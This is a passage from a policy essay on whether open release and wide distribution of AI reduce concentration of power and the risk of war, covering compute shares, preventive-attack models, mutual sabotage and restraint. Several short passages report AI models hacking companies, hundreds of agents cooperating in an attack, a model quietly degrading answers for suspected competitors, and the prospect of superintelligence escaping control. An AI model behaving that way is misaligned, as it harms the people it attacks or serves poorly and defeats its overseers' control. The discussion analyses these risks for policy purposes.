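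If that was not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed a permit each week. The permit would cover every chip or none. Unlike a system that can switch off particular owners' chips, it would not let the signatories cripple one company and spare its rival. The three bodies would still have power over most of the world's AI. He accepts this central authority, provided that it can only call a halt.

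### Narayanan and Kapoor: resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor a similar policy, though their forecast is very different. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not make anyone suddenly more powerful.

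They reject nonproliferation partly because they doubt it can work. Many people know how to train capable models, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They also think nonproliferation would make society brittle. If nearly everyone depended on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect everyone who used them, and if a dangerous model leaked despite the controls, people would have no other defence ready.

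Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. But a spam filter, a browser warning or a bank's fraud check can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore strengthen such defences. They would also fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers and promote competition, including through open models.

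They acknowledge that some of these measures, such as open release, could be risky if superintelligence proved possible and hard to control. So their case depends heavily on their forecast. If a hospital needs five years to adopt a new system, it hardly matters that an open version arrives a few months after a closed one. But if AI can quickly improve itself and act without waiting for institutions to adopt it, those months could be decisive.

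### Does releasing a model disperse power?

Publishing a model's weights lets more people run and modify it. How much power this gives them depends on how good the model is compared with the best models, and on the hardware they can use to run it.

Open models have stayed fairly close to the best in public tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open models reached a given level on its capabilities index about three months after the leading models, on average. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a check on closed laboratories. But the real gap could be larger, because the estimate compares only models that outsiders can test, and developers may train a model to do well on well-known tests without making it equally good at long, unfamiliar tasks.

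The computers are much harder to share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, covers 500 large AI clusters. Companies' share of the clusters' total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The exact shares are uncertain because the sample covers only a minority of the world's AI clusters, but ownership has clearly shifted from universities and governments to companies.

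In a 2017 OpenAI email, Sutskever explained to Musk why competing in AI research had come to require much larger clusters. A large cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments but could not make any single experiment much faster, so a university could compete with Google. Then researchers learned to combine hundreds of chips on one job, and a competitive laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI team had about 100,000 graphics chips, compared with OpenAI's 600.

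The gap has since grown to billions of dollars. Meta spent $31.08 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, and planned to spend at least $130 billion over the year. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, supports open research but accepts that it cannot match such sums. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he writes that the full cost of training a new frontier model is in the billions and that universities are essentially shut out of systems based on their own discoveries.

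Running a large model costs far less than training one, but most households cannot afford to buy the hardware. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need nine 80-gigabyte data-centre chips just to hold them, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. A university or a medium-sized firm could afford that, and other people could rent the hardware by the hour or run a smaller model at home.

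The number of copies each party can run also matters. A company with 100,000 of these chips could run about 11,000 copies of the model at once, while the university ran one. Both would have the same weights, and the university could inspect them, retrain them and keep using them against the company's wishes. But the company could set thousands of copies to work on hacking, research or persuasion. Publishing weights therefore makes people independent of the developer but doesn't bring them close to equal power.

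### When the best model stays in the laboratory

A lag of a few months matters much more when progress is fast. Suppose open models are four months behind and AI capability, measured by the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. If the best open model can do a task that takes a person one week, the frontier model can do one that takes two weeks.

Now suppose that AI begins to speed up AI research and capability doubles every month. A four-month lag then contains four doublings, so the frontier model can do tasks 2^4 = 16 times as long. When the open model can do tasks that take a week, the frontier model can do tasks that take about four months.

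The lead grows if a laboratory uses its best model internally before releasing it. If open developers are four months behind the best *released* model, and the laboratory has been using a better one internally for two months, the total lag is six months.

| Capability doubles every | Open models 4 months behind | Open models 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times |

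These ratios describe task length, and a model that can do tasks 16 times as long is not necessarily 16 times as powerful. The lag might also shrink, because open developers could use AI to speed up their own research, but they would have weaker models and fewer chips. They also could not distill a model that nobody outside the laboratory could query. If capability doubled every month, they would have to cut a six-month lag to one month to stay within one doubling of the frontier.

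Zuckerberg sees this danger too. He writes that a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. If only one laboratory did this, and it had 1% of the world's computing power, it would get slightly more intelligence from that 1% than everyone else got from the other 99%.

He answers that several laboratories might start improving their systems in this way at about the same time, and that those committed to distribution should build enough computing power to keep up while still giving the "significant majority" of it to users. But if two laboratories have equally large data centres, and one gives users 80% of its capacity while the other gives them nothing, the second has five times as much left for self-improvement. To keep up while still giving away 80%, the first would need five times the capacity of the second, so a policy meant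 to disperse power would require its supporters to own the largest share of computing power.

Publishing today's models cannot solve this problem, because the advantage comes from unpublished models. A rule requiring laboratories to share their best models soon after training them would do more to spread power, but it would also leave less time to check whether those models are safe. Even Zuckerberg would let directors review each release.

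### Meta's motives and Aguirre's reply

Meta would gain from much of what Zuckerberg recommends. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the company has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that is behind benefits when customers can get something similar to its rivals' main product cheaply or for free. Meta also earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, and PPC Land notes that Zuckerberg's letter never mentions advertising. An agent that knew about someone's health, finances and ambitions could be extremely valuable to advertisers.

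Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see what a user tells an agent. That would protect against surveillance, but Meta would still control the model unless users ran their own copy. He defines alignment as agents sharing their users' goals instead of the company's, within legal and safety limits, but Meta would keep control here too, because it would train the agents and set most of those limits.

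The commercial motive doesn't make the argument false, and people with no stake in Meta accept parts of it. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, calls Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but agrees with him that open models are important. Lane objects that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. He wants as much competition as possible. Konwinski illustrates the need for competition with an Anthropic policy that let its model quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but customers with a good alternative would have had less to fear from it.

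Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, raises the more basic objection that nobody can control a superintelligence. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and he asked what made Meta think that it "or anyone" could control something far more capable. He calls Meta's path one of human replacement and disempowerment, and he wants governments to pause advanced AI and encourage controllable tools instead. If he is right about control, distributing superintelligence widely would not give people power and would only increase the number of systems that might escape.

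Zuckerberg replies that people will not trust an agent with their lives unless it serves them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers must have solved alignment. But people will trust a product that only seems to work. A user can tell whether an agent's cake recipe is good, but not whether a financial plan too complicated for any human to follow secretly serves someone else. Widespread use would reveal many ordinary faults but might not reveal the most dangerous ones.

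Zuckerberg also expects agents to check one another, especially if they come from laboratories with different values. This would help if the agents failed independently, but a billion copies of one model would share the same flaws, and in the Hugging Face incident hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack. Even agents from different developers could check one another and still leave no human in charge. Zuckerberg nearly concedes this when he writes that AI which improves itself is by definition pursuing its own goals. He considers that acceptable as long as people direct most of the world's AI, and says that laboratories should coordinate if they see harmful behaviour. That coordination would require the kind of collective restraint that supporters of a pause want laboratories to practise in advance.

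### Permanent releases and temporary support

Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical weapons as a risk that policy can respond to as evidence comes in. He observes that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". That approach works for a model that Meta hosts, but not for published weights, because nobody can recall them.

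Supporters of open release can reply that a developer can publish weaker models first and see how people use them. They can also argue that concentration of power may be as hard to reverse as a release. That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes restriction is the cautious choice. The argument is weaker for any particular model, because a developer who delays publication by six months can still publish afterwards. It is strongest where a restriction would last for years and apply to almost everyone.

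Releasing an open model also does little to commit its developer to releasing more. Meta had stopped releasing them before Zuckerberg promised to resume. People who have downloaded a model can keep it, but it falls further behind the frontier unless someone trains a successor. After a year without a new release, the frontier would be 8 times as capable as their model if capability doubled every four months, and 4,096 times as capable if it doubled every month. Users would still be independent, but they could no longer use their model to check anyone at the frontier.

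Competition offers some protection if Meta stops publishing its models, since another American company or a Chinese one might continue and users could switch. Zuckerberg's opposition to banning foreign open models helps preserve that option. But each of these developers also publishes for its own reasons, and a change in the law or the market could lead several to stop at once.

Konwinski proposes a shared research commons that would depend less on their goodwill. Universities, companies, governments and charities would pay for large computers, access to the best models and support staff. Leading scientists could work near the frontier without joining one of a few private laboratories. He compares the commons with the internet, which grew on open protocols because particular people decided to keep them open, although large telecommunications companies would have preferred closed systems.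 The comparison is imperfect because anyone can use a published protocol at almost no cost, while every new frontier model needs billions of dollars' worth of computing. Konwinski doesn't expect the commons to match the largest laboratories' budgets, but he hopes that having less money will push its researchers towards methods those laboratories have overlooked.

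## Whether wide distribution makes states and the public feel less threatened

Another argument for wide distribution is that it would reduce fear. A country whose AI was about as good as its rival's would have less reason to attack that rival, and people who used AI every day might find it less alarming. These two claims need different evidence, because governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, while most citizens are probably more worried about jobs, fraud or machines that nobody can control.

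### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. War destroys things that both sides value, so they should be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. But a bargain made today has to hold after the balance of power has changed. This is the commitment problem that the Baruch Plan faced, and it is worse when one side is about to become much stronger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, credit the political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 work with the standard example, in which war can follow even when each side knows everything about the other.

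In this invented example, states A and B divide a prize worth one unit each year. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so all the prizes together are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If they fight, the winner takes everything. B has a 0.5 probability of winning a war today and would lose 1 unit by fighting, so attacking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B.

Suppose that A is building an AI that will reduce B's chance of winning a war to p next year. To avoid a war now, A can offer B this year's entire prize, which is worth 1. But A can't commit to its offers in later years, when it will give B only what B could get by fighting, which is 10p − 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9(10p − 1) to B, and B attacks if p is below about 0.43. B would tolerate a fall to 0.45 but would attack to prevent a fall to 0.1, which would make waiting worth only 1.

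B may attack even if it thinks the AI will probably fail. Suppose the AI will either reduce B's chance of winning to 0.1 or have no effect. If it has no effect, B's future from next year is still worth 4, and if it works, that future is worth nothing. B will attack if it thinks the AI has more than about a 1 in 6 chance of working. If the true chance were just above that, then in about five of every six such wars, B would be fighting to prevent a monopoly that would not have happened anyway.

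B never attacks if it would suffer damage of 4 or more in a war, however weak it expects to become. Attacking would then be worth at most 1, which B can get without fighting by accepting this year's prize. Nuclear war would surely do that much damage, which is the main reason to hope that neither the United States nor China would start one over AI.

However, this assumes that the worst outcome for B is to get nothing. If its leaders expect prison or death, they may value subjugation at −5, whether it comes through defeat now or through A's superiority next year. Attacking is then worth 2.5 minus the cost of war, while waiting for certain subjugation is worth 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so they would attack if the cost of war were below 6. Patell and Guest similarly warn that a government might risk nuclear war to avoid a threat to its country's survival.

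### The country in the lead may also attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war. They applied it to three scenarios of AGI development to examine the political consequences if rapid technical progress continued. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

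The same invented numbers illustrate one possible reason, though not necessarily theirs. Suppose A already has the AI and would win a war today with a probability of 0.9, but B will catch up next year and reduce that to 0.5. A then has a larger advantage to lose than B had, and better odds of winning until B catches up.

| Cost of war to the attacker | B expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 | A expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 |
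|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks (4 against 1 for waiting) | Attacks (8 against 4.6) |
| 3 | Attacks (2 against 1) | Attacks (6 against 2.8) |
| 5 | Waits (0 against 1) | Attacks (4 against 1) |
| 9 | Waits (−4 against 1) | Waits (0 against 1) |

This complicates the case for sharing AI to keep the peace. When B catches up, B has less to fear, but A loses power. If A shares its AI willingly, it has presumably accepted that loss. But if one of A's companies publishes a model, or another country sells B the chips it needs, A may want to stop B before it catches up. One reassuring precedent is that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, although some Americans wanted it to.

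Leaders act on what they expect AI to do. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, asks whether the AI race makes war more likely and answers "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He points out that if policy specialists persuade officials that AI will transform the world, they may make an attack more likely, but if they say little, the officials will be unprepared.

RAND saw a milder version of this in a series of exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to an AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. This suggests that people who agree on the facts could disagree about the response because they have different ideas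 of what AGI is, although an exercise can't show what a president would do.

China's leaders may also have different expectations about AI from America's. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American projects closely, partly because American companies probably can't keep its spies out. But it also notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese government had those doubts, it would have little reason to attack, and there would be little need to reassure it by sharing AI.

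### Is a decisive advantage possible?

Leaders may fear an advantage that no country can gain. To dominate a nuclear-armed state, a country would have to reduce the damage from that state's retaliation to a level it was willing to accept. It would need either to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons before their launch or to stop nearly all of them afterwards. Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not make either possible. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

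A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale. If the plan had 1,000 independent steps that all had to work, and each worked 99.9% of the time, it would succeed only about 37% of the time. The defender can lower the odds further with decoys and can isolate its command systems from outside networks. Even a successful cyberattack on those systems would probably disable them only temporarily.

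A near-perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia, partly out of concern about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. Countermeasures like these might preserve deterrence, but few people would feel safer with a rival's bombs hidden in their cities, and Fearon acknowledges that such measures could be dangerous as well as costly.

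AI could also make a country much richer without letting it conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its survival were at stake.

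Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues object more generally that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They cite a comparison of people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely the threat is.

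Even if Fearon is right, his argument can help keep the peace only if leaders believe it. Karl Mueller, also writing in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do, whatever it can really do. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might not act on fears of a rival's AI, because they may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because cyberattacks might not stop the rival's programme. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion might alarm a rival just as much. AI could also make war more likely over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

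A war could also begin because both sides expect to win. Inspectors can count missiles, but measures of AI ability are imprecise, and a state might not know that a rival had already hacked its weapons. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that this uncertainty is the main danger. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer because states would spend less time guessing what their rivals can do. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments take less care over safety. If Kreps is right, countries could reassure one another somewhat by sharing information about what their AI can do, without sharing the AI itself.

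### Sharing between two powers

Something besides fear of retaliation has restrained nuclear states. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union acquired its own in 1949, yet it used none after dropping two on Japanese cities in 1945. Britain didn't use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, though Argentina had none. Supporters of sharing can cite the bombing of Japan as evidence that a monopoly is more dangerous than a balance, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, but the United States was already at war with Japan when it dropped the bombs.

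A balance of power can also prevent attacks without making anyone feel safe. The United States and the Soviet Union could already do terrible damage to each other when the Cuban missile crisis began, 13 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Deterrence works by making leaders afraid of what will happen if they attack. Two countries with equally good AI might be much less likely to fight than a monopolist and its rival, but still fear each other intensely.

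In the invented example, B waits as long as its chance of winning stays above about 0.43, so A would not have to make B its equal. But a promise to share next year's AI is as hard to believe as any other promise A makes about next year. To reassure B, A would have to give it something that B could keep, and do so before the balance shifted. Sharing AI's profits, as some proposals for limits recommend, would make B richer but might leave it just as likely to lose a war.

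Most of the distribution that companies offer would fail this test, because a company can cut off its subscribers, and published weights fall behind the newest models. Zuckerberg's plan would also restrict chip exports and give the American government the newest models first. Even if billions of people used Meta's models, a Chinese general could reasonably conclude that the plan was designed to keep his country behind.

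Private ownership of the models might not reassure foreign governments. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, which found that they consistently saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. AlphaGo is a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go. An American company can therefore alarm foreign governments even if the US government has no control over it.

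Equality could also make it harder for either side to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and colleagues, considers the argument that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Two countries that are almost level have no such lead to give up. Rendall and colleagues still reject racing for the lead, because this strategy assumes that China will neither attack before the United States wins nor refuse its terms afterwards. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, the reasons for racing are also reasons for a rival to go to war.

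Rendall and colleagues consider three risks: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. Sharing AI might reduce the first two risks between two rivals, but it doesn't make either country's AI easier to control. They recommend sharing safety research instead, because no state wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Sharing knowledge of how to control AI would be less reassuring, however, because it could also help an aggressive government make its AI obey.

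### Possession by many

A world where two countries have similar AI is very different from one where 20 countries, or thousands of companies, have it. Much of the theory covers only the two-country case. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. Results from two-country models may not hold when many others can join the race.

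Political scientists have debated the same problem with nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz held that their gradual spread would make the world more peaceful. A state needs only a few bombs that can survive an attack to deter conquest, and even reckless leaders become careful when a mistake could destroy their country. Scott Sagan answered that organisations, not perfectly rational leaders, control the weapons. Military officers may favour preventive war, leave weapons exposed to attack or follow routines that cause accidents. He expected new nuclear states, especially those with weak civilian control of the army, to be less safe than Waltz assumed.

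The record gives some support to both views. No two nuclear states have fought a full-scale war. But India and Pakistan fought a limited one in 1999, the year after both tested nuclear weapons, and the superpowers had several serious accidents and false alarms. Attempts to get nuclear weapons have also provoked attacks. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. A country that is about to get the weapon may be in more danger than one that already has it or isn't trying to, so even if Waltz is right about a world with more nuclear states, getting there could be violent.

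Waltz's argument is also harder to apply to AI, which has no known equivalent of a small nuclear arsenal that is enough to keep a state safe. Fearon's argument may help here, because nuclear states could still rely on their bombs for protection. But most countries that received AI under wide distribution would have no nuclear weapons.

If many rivals had powerful AI, a state could feel more anxious but have less to gain from a preventive attack. Suppose that a state has ten rivals, each with an independent 2% chance of suddenly pulling far ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, which was enough to make B attack its single rival in the earlier example. But attacking one of the ten would lower that chance by only about two percentage points, and it would give the other nine a new reason to arm. The government might decide to prepare for what its rivals might do instead of attacking.

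More developers also mean more people who can decide to take a risk for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If developers disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious one determines whether anybody builds it. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Wide distribution could therefore reduce the fear that one state will dominate while increasing the danger to humanity. It would also give states a new reason to fear small groups, a threat Fearon considers more serious than a disarming strike.

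### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose another way to prevent a monopoly, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position because their AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

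A rival might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run. If those failed, some leaders might consider bombing data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, states might threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the proposal, praised its candour about missile strikes.

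If MAIM worked, it would ease the commitment problem. B would no longer have to choose between war and depending on A's later generosity, because it could stop A's project with less harm than a war would cause. A would know this and might not try for a monopoly.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Their spies would probably not know enough about the other side's progress to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. Outsiders can see a nuclear test, but they may not be able to tell whether a training run has produced a slightly better chatbot or the first system that can rapidly improve itself.

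Sabotage might also create the fear it is meant to remove. Mueller points out that states can carry out cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations in secret. If the victim can't identify the attacker, threats of punishment are much less effective. The victim might blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary software failure for an attack.

Wide distribution would make MAIM harder to carry out. A state can threaten a rival's largest data centre, but it can't easily destroy a model that thousands of companies in dozens of countries are running. MAIM works best when dangerous projects are few, large and visible. Anyone who favours both policies would need to distribute weaker models while keeping the most advanced training where rivals could attack it.

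Another option is to make attacks less damaging. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare for rapid changes in its opponents' weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. In the earlier example, resilience raises B's chance of winning later, and B can build it without A's permission.

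### Promising not to use a monopoly

Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could reassure its rivals even if it alone had powerful AI. Under the strategy they call restraint, the country would keep its lead but convince others that it would not use AI to threaten their existence. They chose the United States because of its advantages in AI, and they want it to show restraint for its own benefit, since even a war it would probably win could do it enormous harm. Unlike wide distribution, restraint doesn't require the leader to give anyone else dangerous models.

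An announcement alone would persuade few people, because an aggressive government would say the same thing as a peaceful one. A costly signal is more convincing if a peaceful government would be willing to pay for it and an aggressive one would not. Patell and Guest examine four kinds:

- Tying hands makes it costly to break a promise later. For example, a president might promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation.
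- A sunk cost is a price that the government pays now, whatever it does later.
- Installment costs also don't depend on what the government does, but it pays them in the future.
- A reducible cost is one that the government pays at first but can recover by keeping its promise.

Other states can learn little about a government's intentions from sunk or installment costs. A government that hopes to dominate the world has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early war, so it will gladly accept these costs to delay one. Tying hands can work, but only if breaking the promise would hurt the government more than domination would benefit it. If an aggressive government values domination at 100 and would lose only 20 from a ruined reputation, it will break its promise once it can.

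In what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, a penalty that seems enormous today may mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign enemy, and other governments might no longer be able to punish the country. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A foreign government may believe that today's president is peaceful and still fear his successor, or fear that great power will change him.

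The United States could have a stronger incentive not to attack a rival if it put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and used them over the internet. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Losing them might not be enough to deter an attack, though, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force. Patell and Guest consider such arrangements speculative and doubt that the United States would agree to them today.

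A foreclosure guarantee would go further by removing the ability to attack. Developers might build AI that could not design certain weapons, or that refused to do so even when its government asked. Rivals who trusted the guarantee would not need to fear that use of AI. But nobody can yet make AI refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also need proof that no secret system existed, and ordinary scientific research might still produce new weapons. An AI bound by the guarantee might help build a successor that wasn't. Making the rule permanent could prevent this, but it would also make mistakes in the AI's goals harder to correct.

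The United States could soon begin more modest measures. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how a model should behave. Congress could require consultation before the use of force and tighten the rules that let presidents delay reports on covert action. The Defense Department could tell more legislators about secret weapons derived from AI. Any of these measures might backfire if foreign governments took it as a sign that such weapons were close.

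Imperfect measures may be enough to prevent an attack when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get one if it is, and a 60% chance that it would then use it to subjugate others. The chance of all three is about 22%, which is above the 1 in 6 (about 17%) that triggers an attack in the earlier example. If restraint by the United States lowers the chance of subjugation to 40%, the total falls to about 14%, and the United States avoids a war without having to prove that it is peaceful.

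Restraint by a leading country does least to reassure rivals when they are nearly certain that it will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Wide distribution would be most useful then, because a rival with comparable AI would not have to trust the leader's promises. But restraint can start while one country is ahead, and it doesn't depend on dozens of new holders of AI being careful. A leading country could combine the two by sharing some technology with its main rivals and accepting limits on how it uses the rest. Neither policy would reassure citizens who fear their own government.

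### Do people who use AI fear it less?

People who use AI tend to view it more favourably. Familiarity often makes a new technology less frightening, but the difference may instead arise because people who worry less are more likely to start using AI. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 worry about AI, and that 20% of them and 60% of the others decide to use it. Then 10 of the 40 users (25%) and 40 of the 60 non-users (67%) are worried, although using AI has not changed anybody's mind.

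Age, education and work can mislead researchers in the same way. Young graduates with office jobs may both use AI more and be more optimistic about technology in general. Researchers can compare people of similar ages and backgrounds, but they can't easily account for temperament or for bad experiences that made some people stop using AI.

Surveys in the United States give little support to the idea that using AI makes people fear it less. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, concern hardly changed, although the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from about 18% to 34%. Bad news about AI may have offset a calming effect from use, but any such effect was too small to reduce concern overall.

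AI experts are more positive about AI than the public. In a 2025 Pew report, 47% of the experts surveyed were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of American adults. But experts often have careers that depend on AI, and people who were excited about it were more likely to become experts. Expertise doesn't remove the fear of catastrophe either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

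An experiment could separate cause from effect better than these surveys do. Researchers could give a random half of a large group free access to a good AI model for six months and compare the two halves' attitudes. They would need to ask about several fears separately. Someone who finds an assistant helpful with her tax return may worry less about using AI at work but more about losing her job to it. She may also trust the assistant and still object to one company controlling it, or to a foreign government having a better one.

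## Whether defenders can keep up when many people hold powerful AI

Whether distributing powerful AI widely makes people safer depends on how often its holders would try to do serious harm, and how many of those attempts defenders could stop if they had powerful AI too. How safe people feel can differ from how safe they are. Someone who uses an AI assistant every day may come to trust it, but that does nothing to protect her bank from hackers. If a hospital pays experts to break into its network, its staff will probably feel less secure when they read the report, but the hospital will be more secure once it has fixed the flaws the experts found.

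### A thousand holders

In an invented example, 1,000 people and organisations hold a powerful model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of using it to attempt mass harm. The chance of at least one attempt in a given year is about 63%, about the same as if 100 holders each had a 1% chance. If defences stop 99% of attempts, each holder's yearly chance of succeeding falls to 0.001%, and the chance that any holder succeeds falls to about 1%.

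Good defences can therefore offset the risk from a large number of holders. But a 1% yearly risk adds up to about 26% over thirty years, and the defences have to improve as the number of holders grows. With a million holders of the same kind, defences would have to stop 99.999% of attempts to keep the yearly risk at 1%.

The calculation treats the holders as independent, whereas real attackers copy one another. In the extreme case, nobody attacks for 999 years out of 1,000, and then all 1,000 holders attack in the same year. The average number of attacks per year is unchanged, but defenders would face them all at once, and ten attacks would succeed even if defenders still stopped 99%.

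The holders also have equal ability in this example. If ten of them had much better models, and defences stopped only half their attempts, those ten would add about half a percentage point to the yearly risk, half as much as the other 990 combined.

Finally, the calculation assumes that defences don't fail together. Two layers that each stop 90% of attempts will together stop 99% if they fail independently. But if both rely on the same AI model, an attempt that exploits a blind spot in the first may also get past the second. In the worst case, 10% of attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success in a year rises to about 9.5%.

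### When more spending helps the attacker

A common measure of the offence-defence balance is the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if neither outspends the other. They also stress that each kind of conflict has its own balance, which depends on who is fighting and what the attacker wants.

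A wall along half of a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but far more than doubles the effectiveness. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border, and in 1940 Germany invaded through Belgium instead. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

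They find the same pattern in software. An attacker wants flaws that the defender doesn't know about. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender finds and fixes D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
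|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

AI that makes software flaws easier to find helps both attackers and defenders find more of them. This favors attackers at first, and later favors defenders if they can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Defenders may also benefit if both sides have similar tools, because the two sides would then tend to find the same flaws, and defenders can fix any flaw they know about.

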